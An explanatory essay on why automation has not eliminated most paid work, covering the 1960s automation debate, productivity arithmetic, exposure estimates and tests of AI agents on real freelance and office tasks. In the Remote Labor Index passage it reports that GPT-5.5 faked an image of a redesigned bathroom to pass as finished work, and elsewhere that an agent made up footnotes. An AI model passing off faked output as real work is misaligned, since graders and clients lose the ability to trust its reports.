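# Why automation has not ended most paid work

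## The question and the terms it needs

Automation means having a machine or a program do a task that a person did before. In rich countries, tractors and harvesters took over most field work, excavators took over most digging, and computers took over payroll and filing. AI programs now flag possible tumours on medical scans. At each stage, some observers expected machines to leave most people without paid work. In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes named this worry "technological unemployment" and forecast a 15-hour working week. Yet most goods and services still depend on paid human labour.

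In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the economist David Autor (2015) gave the puzzle its usual form. Firms buy most workplace technology to save labour, it does save labour, and inventors keep adding to it, so he asked whether we should be "somewhat surprised" that it has not already wiped out employment for the great majority of workers. Farming employed 41 per cent of the US workforce in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other new technology. Yet the share of Americans in paid employment rose over the same century, as women moved from unpaid work at home into the labour market, and the unemployment rate fluctuated without a long-run rise.

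The pattern has held since Autor wrote. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the employment rate among people of working age averaged 72.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, which the OECD (2026) calls historically high. Among everyone aged 15 and over, including pensioners and students, the share in work was 58 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. Most adults have jobs by either measure. The OECD put unemployment at 4.9 per cent in May 2026, but it also sees signs that the labour market is weakening, especially for young people entering it.

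### The scare of the 1960s

US unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, and many Americans blamed computers and automatic machinery. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public.

In March 1964 President Lyndon Johnson received a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964). More than thirty people signed it, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the publisher of *Scientific American*, and the economists Robert Heilbroner and Gunnar Myrdal (Myrdal agreed "though not entirely so"). Two of the three revolutions it described concerned nuclear weapons and civil rights. The signers called the third cybernation, the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine. They believed it gave almost unlimited productive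 capacity and needed less and less human labour.

The signers argued that most people can buy goods only because they hold a job. If machines displaced them, they would buy less, other workers would lose their jobs, and factories would stand partly idle while people went without. The signers therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. As evidence they cited output per hour, which had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, and an unemployment rate that had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. They estimated that 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count. Three years is a short period from which to declare a new era of production, and these three followed a recession, after which output per hour often rises quickly.

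A White House aide replied in April that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject, so the memorandum came before the official inquiry but did not cause it. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress had fourteen members, ranging from Walter Reuther of the car workers' union to Thomas Watson of IBM. In February 1966 its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, rejected the idea that the country was on the verge of "a glut of productivity".

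The commissioners used a longer series, in which output per hour in the private economy grew by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years up to the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. They thought this a substantial increase but not a sharp break. Without farming, the post-war figure was 2.5 per cent. They wrote that "the basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on slow growth in total spending. Output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960. It then grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, with help from tax cuts, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965 while technical change continued.

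The two groups agreed more on policy than on diagnosis. The commission also asked for a minimum family income, and wanted the government to act as employer of last resort. Its members took the displacement of particular workers seriously. Coal mining, for example, had lost 46 per cent of its jobs in the seven years to 1954.

Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent by the time the report came out, the economist Timothy Taylor writes on the blog Conversable Economist (2014). The commission had won the argument about the 1960s. But Congress had asked it to look only ten years ahead, and Taylor acknowledges that people dispute whether technology will keep eliminating "jobs, not work".

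Wassily Leontief, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, thought the commission had avoided the harder question. In his December 1966 review of its report for The New York Review of Books, he used the example of horses. The US horse population grew until 1910, when it reached twenty million. A commission on horse employment in 1907 would have seen rising numbers, more oats per head and a shortening working year, and would have projected more of the same. Trucks and tractors then replaced horses, and by 1960 only three million remained, as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out in Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. Extra government spending could not have saved the horses' jobs, because machines did the same work better and more cheaply.

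Leontief's comparison is a good reason not to rely much on the historical record alone. It is weaker as a forecast, because draught horses supplied little besides pulling power and could not retrain or vote. Leontief wrote that people would never allow the same thing to happen to them, and he thought the real issue was how workers and the owners of machines would divide the national income. Autor is much more optimistic, but he also accepts that no economic law guarantees every adult a living from work.

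### Tasks, jobs and machines

A task is a unit of work, such as checking an invoice against an order. A job is a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk checks invoices, but also chases missing paperwork, argues with suppliers about wrong charges and warns a manager when something looks like fraud. If a program takes over the checking, the firm has automated one task, and the clerk's job may well continue with the others.

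Augmentation is the use of a machine to help a person do a task that the person keeps. The program might highlight suspicious lines and leave the decision to the clerk. Often the same software could serve either purpose, and managers choose. Hence the advice in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* that AI makes workers more capable only if leaders design and deploy it to augment human judgement. A single technology can also do several things at once. Autor told a panel in June 2026 that "technology automates, it complements" and it creates new kinds of work as well, according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*

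Technical capacity means what existing machines could do at an acceptable standard, whatever the cost. Adoption means that a firm or worker uses a technology. The gap between them can be wide. A robot that could clean a hotel room for $500 would add to technical capacity, but probably no hotel would buy one. Laboratory demonstrations and benchmark scores are evidence about capacity, but researchers studying adoption have to look at what firms and workers do.

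### From a capable machine to fewer paid hours

Five things have to happen before a new machine reduces the total amount of paid work:

1. The machine can do the task at an acceptable standard.
2. Using it costs less than paying a person, once the firm has counted everything.
3. Firms adopt it.
4. The labour that goes into each unit of output falls.
5. Total paid hours fall.

The chain can break at any link. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted machines "capable within 20 years of doing any work a man can do" (*Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Chicago Booth Review, November 2026). His forecast failed at the first link because the machines did not arrive on time. Car windscreens are an example of a break at the second. Robots fit them on the assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but Autor noted in 2015 that repair firms still sent technicians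 to replace broken ones because no robot could handle the variety at a reasonable cost. Delays at the third link can last decades. The National Commission found that steam and diesel locomotives ran side by side for at least 30 years.

Breaks at the fourth link are harder to see from outside. A firm installs the invoice program, and its clerks spend the time it saves correcting its mistakes or pursuing disputes they used to let go. The firm has adopted the technology but still pays for as many hours per invoice as before. When the break is at the fifth link, labour per invoice falls, but the firm handles so many more invoices that its clerks work as many hours in total.

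Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He makes an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. The chain is one reason to take his argument seriously, since a laboratory result acts directly on the first link only. But a much more capable machine may also be cheaper to run and easier to install, so progress on the first link can help with the second and third.

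### Hours, output and productivity

The last two links rest on an identity, that is, an equation that holds by definition:

total hours worked = output × hours per unit of output

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, the inverse of the last term, so total hours also equal output divided by labour productivity. Hours therefore fall only when labour productivity grows faster than output. For small yearly changes, the growth rate of hours is roughly the growth rate of output minus that of productivity. If output grows by 2 per cent a year and productivity by 3 per cent, hours shrink by about 1 per cent a year, or 9 per cent over a decade.

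Take an office that handles 10,000 invoices a month in 1,000 hours of clerks' time, which is 0.1 hours (six minutes) each. Half of that time goes on checking and half on everything else. A program then takes over all the checking. Labour per invoice drops to 0.05 hours and productivity doubles, from 10 invoices an hour to 20. What happens to total hours depends on how many invoices now come in:

| | Invoices a month | Hours per invoice | Total hours |
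|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 10,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| After, same volume | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 |
| After, volume doubles | 20,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| After, volume triples | 30,000 | 0.05 | 1,500 |

The software performs identically in the last three rows. The row the office ends up in depends on its customers, so an engineer could not predict it from the software alone. For a whole economy, the sum must also include the hours of the people who write, sell and maintain the software.

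Post-war American farming is close to the second row. Between 1947 and 1964, according to the commission's figures, farm productivity rose by 5.7 per cent a year and farm output by only 1.4 per cent, which implies that total hours worked on farms fell by about half. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell somewhat less, by 42 per cent, because the average farm working year also shortened, from 2,544 hours to 2,262. Across the whole economy, output per hour rose by 81 per cent between 1947 and 1965, so an industry with average productivity growth needed far less labour per unit. Total employment still rose by nearly 22 per cent, because output grew faster than productivity.

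The commissioners used the same arithmetic to look ahead. They expected productivity to rise by about 2.8 per cent a year, the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent a year, and hours per worker to fall slowly. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising, and they admitted that the US economy had seldom, if ever, grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for long.

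An identity does not by itself show whether higher productivity causes higher output, and the ratio of output to hours can mislead about what is producing the output. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, illustrates this with farm horses. When tractors replace horses and the harvest stays the same, output per remaining horse rises sharply, though the horses did nothing to cause the increase. Similarly, output per hour can rise whether workers have become more valuable or there are just fewer of them.

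### Three claims that people confuse

Forecasts about automation often mix up the claims that tasks will disappear, that occupations will disappear, and that paid work as a whole will disappear. These claims need different evidence, and the first can be true even if the other two are false.

Machines often take over individual tasks, and hardly anyone is now paid to alphabetise a list of names. Whole occupations disappear less often, although the car did away with most of the work of blacksmiths and stable hands. More commonly, an occupation keeps its title while the work changes, as the commission noticed in 1966. Even when an occupation shrinks almost to nothing, its former members and their children may find other paid work, as most of those who left American farming did.

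Radiology is a well-documented example of moving from the first claim to the second. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet the country is short of radiologists, Matt Robinson reports in Chicago Booth Review. He distinguishes the task of reading a scan from the job of radiology. The case shows that a forecast can be broadly right about the technology but wrong about the occupation. It does not show that AI creates work for radiologists, because an ageing population accounts for part of the shortage.

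Readers can make a similar mistake with estimates of exposed jobs, such as Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's figure of 47 per cent for the United States, by taking them for predictions of unemployment. People in the AI industry also differ in what they predict. Elon Musk has made the third claim outright, saying that in a benign future "probably none of us will have a job". Chicago Booth Review reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that within five years half of all junior office jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent. Unemployment of 20 per cent would be about four times the OECD's rate in May 2026, but four-fifths of the labour force would still have work.

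## What machines could do: estimates and tests of technical capacity

Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, like most of the figures that followed it, concerns only whether a machine could do the work to an acceptable standard. Researchers can assess this by rating written descriptions of jobs, which is cheap and covers the whole economy, or by giving a machine a real piece of work and having people grade the result. The best-known figures come from ratings, but graded tests show much more clearly what present AI can do.

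### How an exposure score is made

Exposure is an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Most researchers start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks of roughly a thousand occupations. Experts rate whether the technology could handle each task. Sometimes a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does the rating instead. The researchers average the ratings within each occupation, then weight each occupation by the number of people in it to get a figure for the whole economy.

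Suppose the entry for an accounts clerk lists ten tasks, and the raters think a program could handle six of them. The clerk's exposure is then 60 per cent. This figure is based on the raters' opinions of one-line descriptions, not on measurements. The description "Check invoices against orders", for example, doesn't mention that a supplier might send photographs of handwritten bills. A simple average also gives a task that takes five minutes a week the same weight as one that fills every morning.

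### Frey and Osborne, and the replies

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, rated whole occupations in their 2013 paper. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled each of 70 occupations as automatable or not, given the best equipment of the time and plenty of data. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine O*NET measures of abilities they thought machines lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent held 47 per cent of US jobs, and Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do them within "a decade or two". They did not estimate how many of those jobs would be lost.

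Bookkeeping and accounting clerks scored 98 per cent for risk of automation. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and found that only 24 per cent of those clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. When they re-estimated the risk for each worker, the share of jobs above the same 70 per cent threshold fell to 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Two years later, another OECD team, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, used a larger sample and estimated the share at 14 per cent across 32 countries.

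The choice of unit alone changed the estimate by a factor of three to five. The lower figures also have a weakness, because they assume that contact with other people protects a job. Some of a clerk's conversations happen only because the paperwork is slow, and automating the paperwork would eliminate them.

In 2021 the OECD found that total employment had since grown in all 21 countries it examined. But between 2012 and 2019 it grew by only 6 per cent in occupations at high risk of automation, compared with 18 per cent in those at low risk. The early scores were therefore of some use for ranking occupations, but almost none for estimating how many jobs would soon disappear. The ranking has since become less reliable in one respect, because Frey and Osborne treated originality and artistic skill as obstacles to automation, and within ten years programs were producing illustrations and passable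 prose on request.

### What halving the time of a task means

Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock built the most widely used score of tasks' exposure to language models in 2023, when three of the four worked at or with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted the O*NET tasks into three groups: those that a language model alone could speed up enough to meet this threshold, those that would also need extra software built around the model, and those that would not meet it either way.

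This gives three scores for each occupation. The low score counts only the tasks within reach of the model alone. The high score also counts every task that needs extra software, and the middle score counts those tasks at half weight. If three of the clerk's ten tasks are within reach of the model alone and four more need extra software, the low, middle and high scores are 30, 50 and 70 per cent.

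Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and about 19 per cent had at least half exposed. A model alone could speed up about 15 per cent of all tasks. Extra software raised the share to between 47 and 56 per cent, so most of the exposure depended on products that had not yet been built. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters knew the models well but had not done most of the jobs.

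A score like this does not directly measure how much work disappears. Suppose the clerk works 40 hours a week and the exposed tasks take 24 of them. If a program halves the time for each task, the clerk saves 12 hours and 28 remain. Reading "60 per cent exposed" as "60 per cent gone" would leave only 16. Even a fully exposed job keeps half its hours if the program saves only the minimum time that the definition requires.

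Automating a whole job is technically harder than halving the time a worker spends on it. A program that handles 95 invoices out of 100 correctly can save a clerk a lot of work, because the clerk catches the other five. Without the clerk, the firm pays five wrong bills. To replace the clerk, the program has to detect its own errors or stop making them, and the last few per cent of accuracy can cost more to develop than all the rest.

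### McKinsey's 57 per cent

The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in November 2025 that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 per cent of US work hours. Unlike Eloundou and colleagues, McKinsey counted hours rather than tasks, and included only work that machines could take over, not work they could speed up. The firm warns in *Agents, robots, and us* that the number "is not a forecast of job losses". Journalists interpreted the estimate in opposite ways. NTD titled its article *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, while Lichtenberg's (2025) article in Fortune was titled *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*.

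The total is made up of 44 per cent for AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) and 13 per cent for robots. NTD notes that it is based on the assumption that companies redesign their workflows around the machines. McKinsey's estimates for ten European countries are almost the same, at 44 per cent for agents and 14 per cent for robots. Both sets of numbers come from the later of two scenarios based on expert estimates. In the earlier scenario, the potential is 60 to 70 per cent of work hours worldwide.

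In 2017, before anyone outside a few laboratories had used a large language model, McKinsey estimated that machines could automate almost half of paid activities worldwide. The two studies cover different areas, so their figures are not exactly comparable. Still, the rise from almost half to 57 per cent looks small given how much the software improved in between, which suggests that the experts' assumptions account for much of the result. Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, instead starts from tasks for which people already use AI at work.

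### Tacit knowledge, movement and perception

Most people can recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle but could not write down how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge was a severe obstacle to automation while programmers had to spell out every step. They could write rules for a payroll, but not for noticing that a customer was about to lose patience. Autor has used the idea to explain why computers replaced so much routine clerical work and so little of the work around it.

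Machine learning avoids part of the problem. A program can find patterns in thousands of scans that doctors have already labelled, so nobody has to write rules for what a tumour looks like. But this requires examples and some way to mark an answer right or wrong. Both are easy to find for computer code, which either runs or fails, but hard to find for judgments such as a designer's sense that a chart is too crowded or an editor's sense that a paragraph is slightly off.

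In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but no one could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing, walking and grasping feel effortless to people because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. People therefore misjudge which jobs are difficult for a machine.

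McKinsey's figures imply that AI agents could do about two-thirds of the US work hours that require no physical ability, while robots could do less than two-fifths of the hours that require it.

Outside factories and warehouses, driving is the best example of physical work that machines now do without a worker present. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though the company maps each area first and keeps staff on call for cars that get stuck. Machines have progressed more slowly at housework. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, but acknowledged that they often made mistakes. When the company 1X opened orders for a household robot that October, it planned to have human operators steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

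The software that controls robots is improving quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in November 2026 on RoboDojo Sim, a test in simulation, compared with 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. But simulated hands do not wear out, and a simulated floor has only the clutter that a programmer put there. So although the score is good evidence that models can plan movements, it is weak evidence that a robot could clean an unfamiliar bathroom.

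### The Remote Labor Index

For work done on a computer, researchers can give machines the work itself instead of relying on job descriptions. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI did this with freelance projects, as described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding many that were unsuitable, they kept 240. Each project consists of a client's brief, any files the worker needs, and the finished work a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours, which raised the average to 28.9 hours and $633.

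An AI agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. Human graders then compare its product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, which is another example of Polanyi's problem. They switched to overall judgements. Graders agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time.

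At the launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The following July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a new high of 16.1 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives that figure as 15.8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic listed 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

| System | Projects completed | Figure from |
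|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

(The GPT models are OpenAI's, and the Opus and Fable models are Anthropic's.)

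This rise is partly due to better working conditions for the agents. In the first round, they had one hour per project and little relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. By the summer of 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second AI agent criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. But better conditions did little for the older models. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 reached only about 4 per cent even though the testers had already extended the time limit and added software, so most of the later gain probably comes from better models.

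The 41.3 per cent score also depends on how the test was run and graded. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high effort", a setting for how much computation the model spends on a problem, and used a higher setting on at least one other test. Its table leaves the grading method to a separate technical document, but the method can greatly affect the score. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a grader had to open the 3D file to notice. The safest comparison is therefore within Anthropic's own table, where the score more than doubled from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

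How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. In coding, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI too, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Models finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly. This makes it harder to forecast automation by plotting how long a task AI can manage each year.

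The index covers only part of remote work, with projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes physical work, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose results take months to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end programming, which is hard to inspect in a web browser but which AI does well. The remaining projects lean towards design, video and 3D modelling, where models have been weaker than with text. The automation rate could therefore overstate or understate how much remote work in general AI can do.

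### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Freelance projects are unusually well defined, since the client has already decided what they want and written it down. Staff at the research group Epoch AI wanted to know how well AI would do the work in their own office.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own work. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, and the site ran but gave wrong numbers. Another wrote an article that was still so bad after about forty comments that Ho would rather have started again. The third and dullest task was copying a finished article from Google Docs into two publishing systems, which takes Ho about two hours. One agent could not reliably copy and paste, and another moved the text but made up the footnotes. Ho saw this as an example of Moravec's observation,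 even though the task was entirely on a computer. He gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the website task by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028.

Ho's colleagues then ran a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

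A score of 65 per cent is not good enough for Epoch, because a manager would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces of work. The missing 35 per cent also tended to be the hard part. GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas an experienced researcher would first have suspected the set-up. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but put so much into one chart that it was hard to read.

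Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

Epoch's sample is tiny, and its staff were grading their own possible replacements. But its tests have an advantage over almost all the others, because the graders knew exactly what the work was for and would have had to use it.

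### Has capacity been overstated, or is it rising fast?

Fable 5.2 completed about two-fifths of the freelance projects and none of Epoch's tasks. Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, offer an explanation that fits both results. They examined the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of paid work, APEX-Agents and OpenAI's GDPval. The best model had already matched or beaten human experts on 74 per cent of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations. The top score on APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, was 30 per cent.

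In all three tests, the agent receives one set of instructions, which no one changes or adds to during the task, and hands in one result. Only APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files that the agent must sort through. Employees spend much of their time finding out what the task is, but in these tests the instructions already define it. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not mean that AI could replace the people in these professions. They expect that workers would delegate more and spend more of their time checking, as programmers already do.

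After using the AI system Fable 5.2, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He thinks its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts. His claim excludes physical work, dealing with other people and "most actual jobs", in which using a computer is one task among many.

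The two views conflict less than they appear to. Brand and Burnham are right that a score on self-contained projects overstates how much of a job a machine could take over, and the gap between the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's results supports them. But their objection does little to explain why the scores have risen, because the projects were just as self-contained in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them. That figure was badly out of date 13 months later. Agents have also improved at operating a computer, which is where they failed in Ho's copying task. Anthropic lists a score of 89.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests this skill.

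Rising test scores may also affect actual work quite suddenly. When a machine's output reaches only 65 or 80 per cent of the required quality, a person still has to find and fix the faults, and may save little time. Once the output is reliably good enough, the person can stop checking most of it. Hong and colleagues saw this happen with making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually got the chart right at the first attempt, so they dropped the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

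## What is actually automated: surveys, usage records and robot counts

No statistical office counts automated tasks, so researchers rely on AI companies' usage logs, surveys of managers and workers, and robot suppliers' sales figures. For AI in the United States, results for a single winter range from 18 to 78 per cent, depending on what the researchers counted.

### How observed exposure works

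Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculate observed exposure from records of the use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in five steps:

1. List the tasks of about 800 occupations from O*NET.
2. Keep those that Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings class as exposed, with or without extra software.
3. Count a task as covered only if people use Claude for it often enough at work. All other tasks score zero.
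4. Give a covered task full weight where Claude does the work by itself, and half weight where it helps a person.
5. Average the scores within each occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

Suppose a model could speed up seven of the accounts clerk's ten tasks, and the records show enough use for four of the seven. Claude does two of those four alone, and these fill 25 per cent of the clerk's week. It helps with the other two, which fill another 20 per cent. The clerk's observed exposure is 25 plus half of 20, or 35 per cent.

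The 2023 ratings imply that a model could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was only 33 per cent. Programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers scored 67 per cent. Thirty per cent of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations that scored zero.

Step 4 gives half weight to tasks where Claude only helps, so programmers who used its help with every task but never let it work alone would score 50 per cent. A score of 33 per cent means that people may have used Claude for more than a third of the work. The half weight is a judgement about what threatens jobs, and it accounts for some of the gap between 94 and 33. But much of the gap reflects a real lack of use. For example, the 2023 raters thought a model could easily speed up authorising drug refills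 for pharmacies, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no one using Claude for it. They suggest that legal limits, special software and the need for human checks may hold back such uses.

The records come only from Anthropic. A call centre that runs entirely on OpenAI's models adds nothing to the score, so total AI use must be higher than the measure shows, and Claude's popularity with programmers probably pushes them up the ranking. The old capability ratings distort the count of use less than the estimate of capacity, because tasks rated as out of reach make up only 3 per cent of Claude's recorded use. Models can do much more than they could in 2023, so the gap between capacity and use may be wider than Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show.

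A logged prompt is also weak evidence that someone relies on AI. Prompts take almost no effort to write, so one could come from someone playing with a new tool or from someone who depends on it, as Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) point out. Their paper, *Who Delegates to AI?*, looks for firmer evidence in about 888,000 "skill" files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each file gives an AI agent standing instructions for a recurring task, and its writer has presumably decided to hand that task over. The researchers measured how closely the files' descriptions resemble O*NET's task descriptions. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the match was weaker where pay was higher, even though many of those jobs look technically suitable for AI.

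This index can only rank occupations. It also has its own weakness, because a file about reviewing contracts resembles a lawyer's work whether or not any lawyer uses it.

### What firms report

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it added more detailed questions. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services it reached 50 to 60 per cent.

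Some 57 per cent of these firms used AI in three or fewer functions, with sales and marketing the most common. Sixty-six per cent used it solely to augment tasks, and only 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Job cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it.

These answers are good evidence against large-scale replacement of workers by that winter, but they would miss slower changes. A firm whose clerks each handle twice as many invoices as before could truthfully say that it only augments tasks. If it leaves a post empty when someone retires, the manager may not count that as a job cut.

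The share of firms using AI was 19.8 per cent in early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the preceding months it had risen among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. The share was 37 per cent among firms with 250 employees or more and about 14 per cent in retail. By December the national share was about a quarter, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

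The bureau also asks firms that don't use AI why they don't. In the winter of 2023–24, the most common answer was that AI did not apply to the business. This answer is hard to interpret. A roofing firm may be right that AI can't do its roofing but overlook that AI could help with quotes and invoices, and the answers predate most of what AI can now do. But more than half of US firms have fewer than five employees, and many of these do have little office work to automate.

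### What workers report

The most detailed survey of workers is a quarterly one of about 5,000 American adults under 65. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses four rounds of it, from August 2025 to May 2026. The survey asked about generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Workers named their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks according to O*NET. They then marked which tasks were part of their job and which they regularly used generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

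In May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20 per cent of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but the share passed 70 per cent in only about one in six. Rates were lower for individual tasks, fewer than 3 per cent of which had an adoption rate above 50 per cent. The highest rate was 61 per cent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

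Exposure scores predicted only part of this pattern. Eloundou and colleagues' high score implied that 54 per cent of receptionists would be using AI, but only 8 per cent were. Use was also far below the prediction among bank tellers and medical secretaries. Confidential data, fixed procedures and little incentive to experiment could each explain the gaps, but the survey does not show which of them did.

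People doing the same task often differ in whether they use AI for it. The task itself explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in use. Adding each person's general tendency to use AI across all their tasks raised that to 44 per cent. Age, sex, race and education accounted for very little of this. So if one clerk drafts letters with AI and another with the same duties does not, the software's limits are unlikely to be the reason. The second clerk's employer may forbid it, or the clerk may never have learned to use it well.

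The survey's results for single occupations are somewhat unreliable, because an occupation needed only 20 responses to be reported. The reported rates of AI use among construction equipment operators (61 per cent) and laundry workers (49 per cent) are hard to believe. The rates for large groups and the broad contrast between office and manual work are much more reliable.

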